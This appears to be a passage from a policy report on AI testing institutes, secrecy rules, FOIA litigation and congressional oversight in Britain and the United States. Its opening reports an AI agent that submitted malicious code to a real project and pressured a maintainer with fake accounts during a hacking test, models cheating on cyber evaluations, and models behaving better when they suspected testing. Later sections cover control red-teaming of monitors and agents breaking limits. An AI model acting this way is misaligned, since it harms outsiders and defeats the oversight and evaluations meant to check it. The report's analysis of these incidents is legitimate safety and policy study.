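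The institute also studied a failure in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in July 2026, staff were testing how well AI agents could hack, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

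In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not make attacks less frequent. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so the problem wasn't simply a failure to recognise the harm. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have been better behaved or just more suspicious.

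Here a routine hacking test led to alignment research. Earlier in July, the institute had also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In both cases security work produced evidence for safety work, though the two can compete for staff. The test also put a stranger's software at risk, which reflects poorly on the institute's own security.

### The American centre

The American comparison is based more on stated duties and draft guidance than on a list of research teams. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the renamed centre's duties in June 2025, he did not mention loss of control, bias or jobs.

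Foreign models probably gained the most attention. The centre ran its own tests of Chinese models and, in July 2026, worked with the British institute to test Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. They found it less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models.

NIST is taking comments until 22 February on the centre's November draft about measuring uplift, the extra help people get from a model. The British institute had been doing such studies for some time. In *Our First Year*, its leaders, Ilott and Leung, compare them to medical trials. The studies resemble Anthropic's bioweapon trials, with novices or computer science students among the participants.

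A model's frightening answer may add nothing to what a search engine would have found, so it is important to compare people with and without a model. In tests before the 2023 safety summit, AISI found that models and web searches often gave similar information. Models were sometimes better at coaching a user through a problem, but they made frequent mistakes that could set a novice back.

Uplift is a good measure of misuse, but it only applies when a person wants to do something, so it can't measure what a model might do without being asked. Not all of the centre's other drafts are so specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers how to make test results valid and reproducible, which would help someone testing for bias as much as someone testing for bomb-making.

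The centre returned to loss of control in October 2026, when it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing advice on agents that break their limits. So the 2025 omission was partly a change in wording, though it is unclear how much the centre's staff worked on the subject in between. The centre has not similarly returned to bias in the ordinary sense of unfair treatment.

### When there is no attacker

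The October guidance quotes the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident. An incident endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or violates the law or certain policies. The first part describes an intruder much better than an AI agent. If a company gives an agent access to its bank account and the agent sends a payment nobody asked for, no one has stolen a password or broken in. The payment might count as a policy violation, but that category gives investigators little idea of what to look for.

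The "control incident" that NIST, NSA and CISA defined in October fits this case better, because it need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery. An agent can also cause a control incident by breaking an "implicit" limit, one its operator never wrote down. This is sensible, since nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do, but it will lead to arguments about what the operator intended. The agencies also defined a near-miss, an idea familiar from aviation safety.

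The British institute's control team extended the old categories in a different way, by treating the model itself as the attacker. Suppose an AI company uses an agent to write code and wants to know whether the agent could secretly copy out sensitive data. A "red team" plays a hostile agent and tries to copy the data while the company's monitoring is running. If the red team fails, a real agent would probably fail too, provided that the red team got the most out of the model, the monitoring works as well in real use as in the test, and the developers left a cautious margin for error.

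Testers can use this method without knowing the model's goals, because they assume the worst and check whether the defences hold. The control team also planned to study which lessons from security against human threats apply to AI agents, and the skills of security professionals are useful for that work.

One model gave worse career advice to poorer teenagers. Pretending that it is a spy would not help anyone find the fault. The case also isn't a control incident, because the model answered a user's request for advice and took no action outside its limits. That new category covers AI systems that break their operators' rules, so it excludes systems that follow the rules but treat people badly.

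Two NIST publications from November 2026 show how much the risks a document covers depend on whether it starts from attacks or from incidents. A draft announced by NIST (2026) classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. That is reasonable for a document about attacks, but it leaves out faults that involve no attacker. A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had announced a report that counts misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as sources of incidents, alongside attacks. The report, which followed a May workshop with more than 400 participants, proposes updating the agency's cybersecurity guidelines. Malfunction is a much wider category than control incidents, so an office that used it could study far more of the harm that models cause by themselves.

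### Is the security label good or bad for this work?

On the day of the British renaming, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, warned that the institute would look only at harms with "a clear perpetrator". Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares this to worrying only about the pilot of an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The analogy is good, but the prediction was mostly wrong about Britain. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that risks could come from the models themselves, and the institute's research since then has supported his statement. The warning was more accurate about the duties that Lutnick announced that June.

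Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, warned instead that "under the banner of security" the government might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and approve systems before they were ready. She was particularly concerned about military use, because models can have security holes and may leak sensitive training data. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. She did not mention bias in her statement, so the loss of work on bias is a separate objection.

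A list of topics cannot answer Khlaaf's criticism, because an institute could study every risk badly. There is some evidence that the institute studies risks in depth. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated hacking tests, which it supplemented with human experts because automated tests can miss the limits of a model's ability. It had also built 50 tasks to check whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Its leaders insisted in 2024 that they never endorse a model as safe, but a ministry that wants to buy one may not distinguish between testing a model and endorsing it.

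Her point about industry is harder to dismiss. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation from the companies it tests, and it has signed or deepened partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Cutting these ties would make the institute more independent but might end its access to unreleased models. A law could give it both independence and access. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, and they called this step critical to its power and independence.

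The case for the security label is that it shields an office from politicians who dislike "AI safety" and also wins money and access for work on catastrophic risks. Some access depends on being part of the security world, as DSIT argued at the start about tests that need very sensitive knowledge. The largest sums for alignment research came after the renaming.

However, much of the access came before the label, so the label can't have caused it. By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all working with it. The funding is better evidence of the label's effect, but AI systems were also becoming more capable and more worrying, which could have increased budgets whatever the institute was called. The label more plausibly protected the work than created it. An official who wants to study loss of control can now describe a runaway model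 as a threat to the country. It would be much harder to make that case about a model that steers poorer teenagers away from careers in diplomacy.

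## What does secrecy keep the public from knowing about AI risk?

Anyone can read how Britain's AI institute found that a model gave worse career advice to poorer teenagers, and a university could repeat the test. Outsiders cannot check the NSA's tests of hacking ability in this way, because they do not know the tasks, the threshold or which models have passed it. Several rules keep such information secret, and each has its own limits.

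### How the secrecy rules work

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. It has nine exemptions, and the ones that matter most for AI match the main kinds of official secrecy.

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act protects classified information, and presidents set the classification rules by executive order. Barack Obama's 2009 order lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may not classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. An AI company's private test of its own model is therefore not normally classified, but the NSA's test of the same model can be.

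The rule is stricter for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make them is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until officials decide otherwise. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had no access to classified files. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. If an AI model worked out a missing detail of a bomb, its answer might be secret as soon as it appeared, though it is unsettled whether the Act applies to AI output. Agencies can withhold this material under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that another law keeps secret.

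Controlled unclassified information, such as details of weak points in a government network, is less sensitive than classified information, but a law or government-wide policy still requires agencies to protect it. Staff can read it without a clearance if they need it for their work. The label may make them reluctant to share a document, but it is not by itself a legal reason to refuse a FOIA request.

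Companies want secrecy too, since testers see their products before competitors do. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI, published in the Federal Register, calls for "nondisclosure requirements" when developers hand over models. An agency cannot exempt records from the Freedom of Information Act by signing a contract, but the law's Exemption 4 lets it withhold trade secrets and confidential business information obtained from outside the government. Federal employees who leak a company's trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison.

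Finally, Exemption 5 protects the government's internal discussions, including legal advice and some communications with the president.

### The pause in June

The American testing centre, then called CAISI, used to publish some of its results. It released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

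On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, links the instruction to concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

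The Journal's story also describes a rivalry. It called the order a win for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI could not block a release, so much of its influence probably came from its reputation, which depended partly on published work. Secrecy may have both protected the country and strengthened one office against another.

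### Did the centre stop publishing?

Five weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI published a 21-page assessment of the abilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI compared it with earlier American and Chinese models and described the tests and statistics. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models the centre had tested, but NIST warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. A hospital choosing a model could use this information.

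NIST's list of the centre's news also includes a joint test with the British institute and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In October the centre helped write the guidance on control incidents, and in November NIST released its draft on measuring uplift.

All of this is compatible with the reported pause. The October and November documents explain methods and contain no results for particular models. The tests the centre published over the summer were of Chinese models. The list includes no report after June on a new American frontier model. In late 2024, under its original name, the centre published such a report, on OpenAI's o1, with its British counterpart.

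Most likely, officials wanted the centre to stop describing what American models can do but did not mind it describing Chinese ones. But the instruction is not public, and it may have been brief or narrower than the Journal's sources thought. By November it was even harder to tell who decided what the centre published, because officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

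The pause may also have changed less than the headlines suggest, because NIST's list includes only a handful of the dozens of evaluations CAISI had completed by May.

Some findings about American models still came out through companies, though companies are more likely to repeat praise than criticism. Scale AI published the results of its DualChem chemistry test in October. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic told the public that CAISI had praised its new safeguards.

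### The unpublished framework

Trump's order required a classified benchmark, but it did not require officials to either publish the framework for voluntary reviews or keep it secret. Officials finished the framework in August, and Constantin (2026) described it as unclassified but not public in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. An official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Three people told Axios that the White House had no plans to release it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished in September, according to Watson and Rinaldi's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

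Mitchell reports that even the companies that saw the final text had to rely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph it. One person summed up the text's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". According to Mitchell's sources, the framework also gives companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. This gap became more obvious after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

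*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, partly fills the gap in public information about AI risk. Two of its ten practices are notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but both are voluntary.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In its complaint, it called the reviews a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

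Setting out the organisation's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes that the executive branch set up the reviews without "legal authority of any kind". That goes too far, since presidents can direct their agencies by executive order. But no act of Congress created the reviews, and the government has not publicly explained their legal basis.

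The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of the redactions. Readers could learn that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussion, but not much else.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which are listed in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

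| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 27 emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement in September. The agreement may have concerned when the government would answer rather than what it would release. In mid-September, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that she expected to settle a schedule soon.

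The public can still learn something from the list of withheld records. The framework is only seven pages long. Officials were telling companies which partners could have early access five weeks before the date on the framework, so this part of the practice came before the rules. The only record they identified on legal authority is a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. They listed nothing on the terms for joining Gold Eagle.

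Some of the exemptions fit the framework better than others. Exemption 1 covers it only if officials properly classified it. If they did, either Constantin was wrong to call it unclassified in August or they classified it later. Obama's order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. If the framework was already classified in August, every company employee who read it should have had a clearance.

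The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for its Exemption 3 claim. Congress passed the act to encourage companies to share signs of hacking and ways to stop it. The framework might contain some of that information, but rules for submitting a model seem rather different.

Exemption 5 is also a doubtful basis for withholding the framework, because officials had finished it and shown it to outsiders. Courts generally do not let agencies withhold a final policy as internal discussion. The presidential communications privilege is stronger and can cover finished documents. But in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on development aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely.

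The government has a better argument for using Exemption 4 to withhold the emails. Officials wrote the emails but say they took the partners' names from confidential customer lists that the companies supplied.

The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a record, and judges usually defer to agencies on national security, so Protect Democracy could win most of these arguments and still not get the records. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the arguments. In June, Hickok (2026) wrote in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that outsiders would be unable to get the benchmark's criteria or results through FOIA. Protect Democracy asked for less sensitive information than that but has had little more success.

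### Britain kept publishing

The British institute published more about hacking in 2026 than before, and even reported that its July test had failed, but it still left out most details of its work on chemistry and biology.

British law explains little of this difference. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, ministers can refuse to release anything that came from GCHQ or relates to it. They can also withhold other material on national security or commercial grounds, but must then weigh the public interest in releasing it. The institute publishes mainly because its leaders and ministers have decided it should, and a later minister could decide otherwise.

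Still, the British example suggests that companies will cooperate with testers who publish their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cooperated closely with the institute, which publishes much of its work. Nobody has shown that its reports on hacking helped an attacker, though such help would be difficult to detect.

### What an attacker could learn

Suppose testers find that a new model is very good at breaking into hospital computers. Their report might include a score, the test tasks, the prompts and tools that got the best results, and a way around the model's safeguards.

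Criminals could use a published score to choose a model, but once the model was on sale they could find out the same thing by trying it. The tasks would be more useful to a developer who wanted to avoid review. The prompts and tools are close to a set of instructions and would save an attacker weeks of work. The way around the safeguards is the most dangerous part to publish until the developer blocks it.

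Hickok opposes the secrecy but accepts one argument for it, that adversaries could use a public benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A foreign intelligence service could also combine harmless-looking details from several reports.

American officials do not always keep security weaknesses secret when publishing them could help attackers. CAISI published serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models while people were using them, which could have helped someone attack those users. It is reasonable to treat American models differently on the grounds that OpenAI can fix ChatGPT for everyone, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a public warning may be the only remedy. This is a good reason to keep quiet until a fix is ready, but not afterwards.

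### What everyone else loses

When test results are secret, buyers lose a source of independent advice. A hospital can read CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, but for a new American model it may have only the developer's report. Researchers cannot repeat a secret test or check it for mistakes. Legislators have to write laws about dangers they know about mostly from leaks and company statements. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a court declaration supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

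Secrecy also affects competition. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that open-source developers mostly have not seen them. The advantage may be fairly small for now. Mitchell reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, which also expressly does not restrict open models after release. But a start-up catching up with the leaders cannot tell when the reviews would apply to it.

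Hickok compares AI with medicines, cars and environmental permits, where the government publishes its criteria, takes comments and keeps records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The comparison supports publishing rules more strongly than publishing test results, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker much more than a list of a medicine's side effects would help a poisoner. But that risk does not justify keeping companies from knowing how to appeal.

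The public also cannot judge whether the reviews work. If officials have rejected models, as VandeHei reported, they may have prevented a disaster or delayed harmless products because of a bad test. Without the names of the models or the reasons for rejecting them, the public cannot tell which.

### Ways to publish part of it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants to test their guards, and must report the results to Congress every year in both a classified and an unclassified version. The public can learn how often the guards failed without learning each plant's specific weaknesses. The NSA could similarly publish how many models it had reviewed, how many passed the threshold and how many developers made changes as a result. With so few leading developers, however, even a count might reveal which company's model had raised concerns.

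Officials could also delay publication. Obama's order lets them set a date or an event at which a document stops being classified. A document describing a way around a model's safeguards could be declassified once the developer has fixed the problem. A finding about a model's hacking ability could be declassified once someone releases an open-weight model that can do the same things. The order's usual limit of 25 years would be too long to be useful for AI, since a model may be out of date within a year. But an agency has little to gain from deciding that it is time to publish.

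The Federation of American Scientists has proposed another option, which is to let outsiders with security clearances check the tests. These reviewers could not explain their reasons to anyone without a clearance. The public would benefit more if the reviewers could publish a short verdict and the agency could remove secrets from it but not change the conclusion.

The framework should be the easiest thing to publish, since rules on who reviews a model and how a company can object need not reveal the tasks or the threshold. Publishing the trusted partners' names is riskier, because a hacker who knew which bank or power company had early access to an unreleased model might break in there to steal or use it. Naming only the industries would avoid most of this risk, but it would also make favouritism harder to spot.

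## Who can hold security agencies to account for their AI work?

If officials published the framework for reviewing AI models, people could read the rules, but nobody would have to answer for them. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another. The second party can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences.

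Suppose the NSA sets its secret threshold so high that a dangerous model escapes review, and criminals use the model to shut down hospitals. A congressional committee holds the agency fully to account if it summons the director, reads the tests, concludes that they were careless and cuts the programme's budget. If the director could refuse to hand over the tests, the committee would be guessing. Even with the tests, it would need power over the budget or something else the director cared about, because otherwise the director could hear its criticism without changing anything.

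### The American overseers

Congress supervises agencies through committees, and which committee does so depends largely on the agency. NIST answers mainly to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Their hearings are usually public, and they draft the laws that define NIST's job. On 25 June 2026 the House committee voted unanimously to write NIST's testing centre, CAISI, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with at most $10 million in 2026, and rename the office the Center for AI *Security* and Innovation. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

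The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the NSA. The armed services committees do too, because the agency is part of the Defense Department. The intelligence committees have secure rooms and staff with clearances, and the law requires the executive branch to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They also help set the agency's budget, so on paper they satisfy every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. But they do most of their work in private. Testing a company's product also may not count as an intelligence activity, since the NSA could describe it as part of its other job, protecting government systems. The committees could still ask about the tests, but the agency might have a weaker duty to report them without being asked.

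Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments, can read most records and question staff. They report to Congress as well as to the head of the department, but they can only recommend changes. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers NIST, and the NSA has its own. Moving work from NIST to the NSA therefore changes which inspector oversees it, and the NSA's is probably better equipped to examine classified tests. Either could be dismissed, as President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, in January 2025.

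The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would lose more. It can examine NIST's work and publish what it finds. The Justice Department has disputed its power over intelligence agencies, arguing that Congress gave the job of overseeing them to the intelligence committees. In 2008 the head of the GAO told senators that it had office space at the NSA but did not use it, because nobody in Congress was asking for work there.

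Courts can impose the strongest consequences, as Judge Lin did when she set aside one of the Pentagon's labels on Anthropic. But they can act only when someone sues and shows a concrete injury. Anthropic could point to lost contracts, but a patient harmed in the hospital example probably could not prove that a secret threshold caused the harm. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance for a similar reason. The lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the agency had intercepted their communications.

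Trump's June order also spreads the work across several agencies. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center asks who in government is responsible for the tests and who has the final say on whether a model is safe to release. The Treasury and CISA, which share the benchmarking with the NSA, answer to other committees. If a committee asks the NSA why a model is late, the NSA may say, perhaps truthfully, that another office made the decision.

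### The British overseers

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, so the House of Commons science committee can question its leaders and ministers in public. The government normally replies to the committee's reports within two months but does not have to accept them. The National Audit Office can check whether the institute spends its money well, but is not allowed to question the merits of the policy. The audit office also audits the intelligence agencies' accounts, so moving the institute's work to one of them would affect what the auditors could publish more than what they could examine.

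The signals intelligence agency GCHQ answers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers who can see secret material. The prime minister nominates the members, receives their reports before Parliament does and can remove passages from them. Boris Johnson did not clear the committee's report on Russia until after the 2019 general election. The committee has no power to cut an agency's budget, though it can embarrass the agency.

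Neither committee fully covers joint projects between the institute and security bodies. The intelligence committee covers the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, but its remit does not automatically extend to a team in the science ministry. The science committee covers the ministry but does not normally see secret material. In the early 2020s, the intelligence committee complained that ministers were placing security work in ordinary departments, where no committee could scrutinise it properly. Secret tests can therefore receive less oversight in a civilian institute than they would at GCHQ.

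### Senator Budd's letter

On 26 June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In the letter, which his office released, he asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

Budd wanted the NSA to keep doing the work and to cooperate with CAISI, and he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise." He argued for openness mostly on the grounds of competition with China. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents publication as a way to keep the United States ahead. He argued that published tests help American developers and warn businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models.

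Budd sent the letter to two White House officials and only copied it to the Commerce Secretary, who is formally in charge of CAISI, presumably because he thought the White House had made the decision. A single senator can ask for an explanation and criticise a bad one, but cannot force officials to answer, because subpoenas normally require a committee's support. Three weeks after the letter, CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model, the kind of work Budd had praised, but nothing shows that his letter prompted it.

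### An office with two bosses

By November the centre's place in the government had become less clear, because officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described this arrangement in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, and stayed anonymous to protect people who still worked there. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence while losing independence. The report gives no example of a changed finding.

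Formally, the centre's staff answer to the director of NIST, who was also the centre's acting head, and then to the Commerce Secretary. The science committees can summon either of them. But if White House staff informally choose what the centre tests or publishes, the director can truthfully tell a committee that the choice was someone else's. The committee would then have to find out who gave the instruction, and presidents often refuse to let their close advisers testify. Cairncross and Kratsios are partial exceptions, because the Senate confirmed both and senators expect confirmed officials to appear.

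### The bills

In September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about their companies' products, members of both parties pushed for government testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Hawley was pleased the administration was already doing some of this "informally" but wanted "a little more process around it".

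House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred to let companies regulate themselves, and Trump called the danger a hoax. Talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators had also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) calls a "duty of care". A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Belmore, 1 October 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

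| Proposal | Who would test or oversee models | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Too little support for a floor vote in mid-September |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Homeland Security, which could order a model shut down | Too little support for a floor vote in mid-September |
| Obernolte's bill on the NIST centre | The centre, with a basis in law | Through committee in June |
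| FRONTIER Act | A new office in Commerce, with outside auditors | Introduced in July; revised version by December |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator that licenses models | Introduced by early December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; Commerce could block a release | Discussion draft by early December |

All the bills in the table would put the work in civilian departments. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, which mostly meet in public.

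The act would require large developers to hire independent auditors and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the GAO would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit. This is a sensible precaution because auditors may lose business if they displease those companies.

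A civilian office can escape scrutiny too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the new under secretary, whereas the president nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. The essay attributes this to a drafting quirk, but senators would still have no chance to question one of the most powerful AI regulators in the world before that person took office.

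By December the proposals had become tougher. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it could limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. But most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and the models it was written for would be long out of date by then. Change may come sooner, in January, when Democrats take control of Congress and chair its committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas about AI testing without a new law.

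### The democratic objection

Critics object that a small group of officials and experts is deciding, out of public view, how much risk everyone else should bear. Setting the NSA's threshold is only partly a technical matter, because it means weighing delays to useful models against the risk that dangerous ones reach criminals. People can reasonably disagree about this trade-off, as they do about speed limits. In a democracy, the legislature usually settles such disagreements or at least tells officials what to weigh.

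Voluntary deals bypass the legislature. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. No date was set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These promises are useful, but Congress never voted on them, and breaking one is not in itself illegal.

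Jay Clayton, an intelligence chief, chairs the task force that supervises the accord. In October its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence official, is building a system for companies to report hacks and other problems. The task force can therefore question companies and judge their answers. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so companies have to guess at the consequences of such a failure. The restriction on Fable 5 showed that these can be severe.

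Congress deserves much of the blame, because it left a gap that the White House and the agencies filled. The Brennan Center calls Congress "missing in action" and points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test or license models.

### Is intelligence oversight good enough?

Defenders of the NSA's role can reply that its existing overseers can read the classified tests and cut its funding. A standards office with few staff and no power to block a release is a weak alternative, and public hearings about it may achieve little. Anyone worried about a badly chosen threshold might prefer oversight by seventeen senators with access to it over oversight by all hundred without access.

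The NSA's collection of phone records is a good test of this argument. From 2006 a secret court allowed the agency to gather records of millions of Americans' calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, only about a tenth of which met the legal standard. For about six months afterward, Judge Reggie Walton made the agency get the court's approval for almost every search. This was a real penalty, but the public knew nothing about it or the violation.

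The same system did much worse at deciding whether the programme should exist. In 2011 Congress renewed the law behind it, although the House Intelligence Committee had not passed a classified description of the programme on to other members. Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining why. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," which Wyden knew was false but could not publicly contradict.

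Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the programme to journalists. A federal privacy board later found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The leak also allowed the American Civil Liberties Union to sue, because it showed that the group's phone company was handing over records. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it the following month. Clapper apologised for his answer and kept his job until 2017.

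This is one case, and a famous failure. Successful oversight may stay secret, so the public record probably makes the intelligence committees look worse than they are. Unlike people who do not know that the NSA has their phone records, AI companies know about the reviews and have lawyers, lobbyists and sometimes access to the president. They would complain loudly if a threshold were too strict but would have much less reason to complain if it were too lax, which is the mistake the public has most reason to fear.

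The phone records case suggests that secret overseers would be fairly good at catching NSA staff who broke the rules, for instance by spying with a company's unreleased model while the agency was reviewing it. They would probably be worse at questioning the rules themselves, because members with doubts could not share them with voters or even with most of their colleagues.

Congress has options besides the NSA and a powerless standards office. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST set safety standards and that both the government and outside organisations test models against them. One of her committee's aides suggested dividing the tests by subject, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Tests for nuclear or biological weapons might need national security experts,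 while outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The intelligence committees would then naturally oversee the weapons tests, and the other tests could be done in public.

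## How can the shift be measured in budgets, staff, contracts and records?

Unlike a congressional committee, outside researchers can't order an agency to hand over its files, so they mostly work with what it makes public, such as budgets, job advertisements and contract notices. Officials write these to get money, staff or software, so researchers may find changes in them that nobody announced in a speech. Scholars have used such records to study two European agencies.

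### Mapping the people behind a database agency

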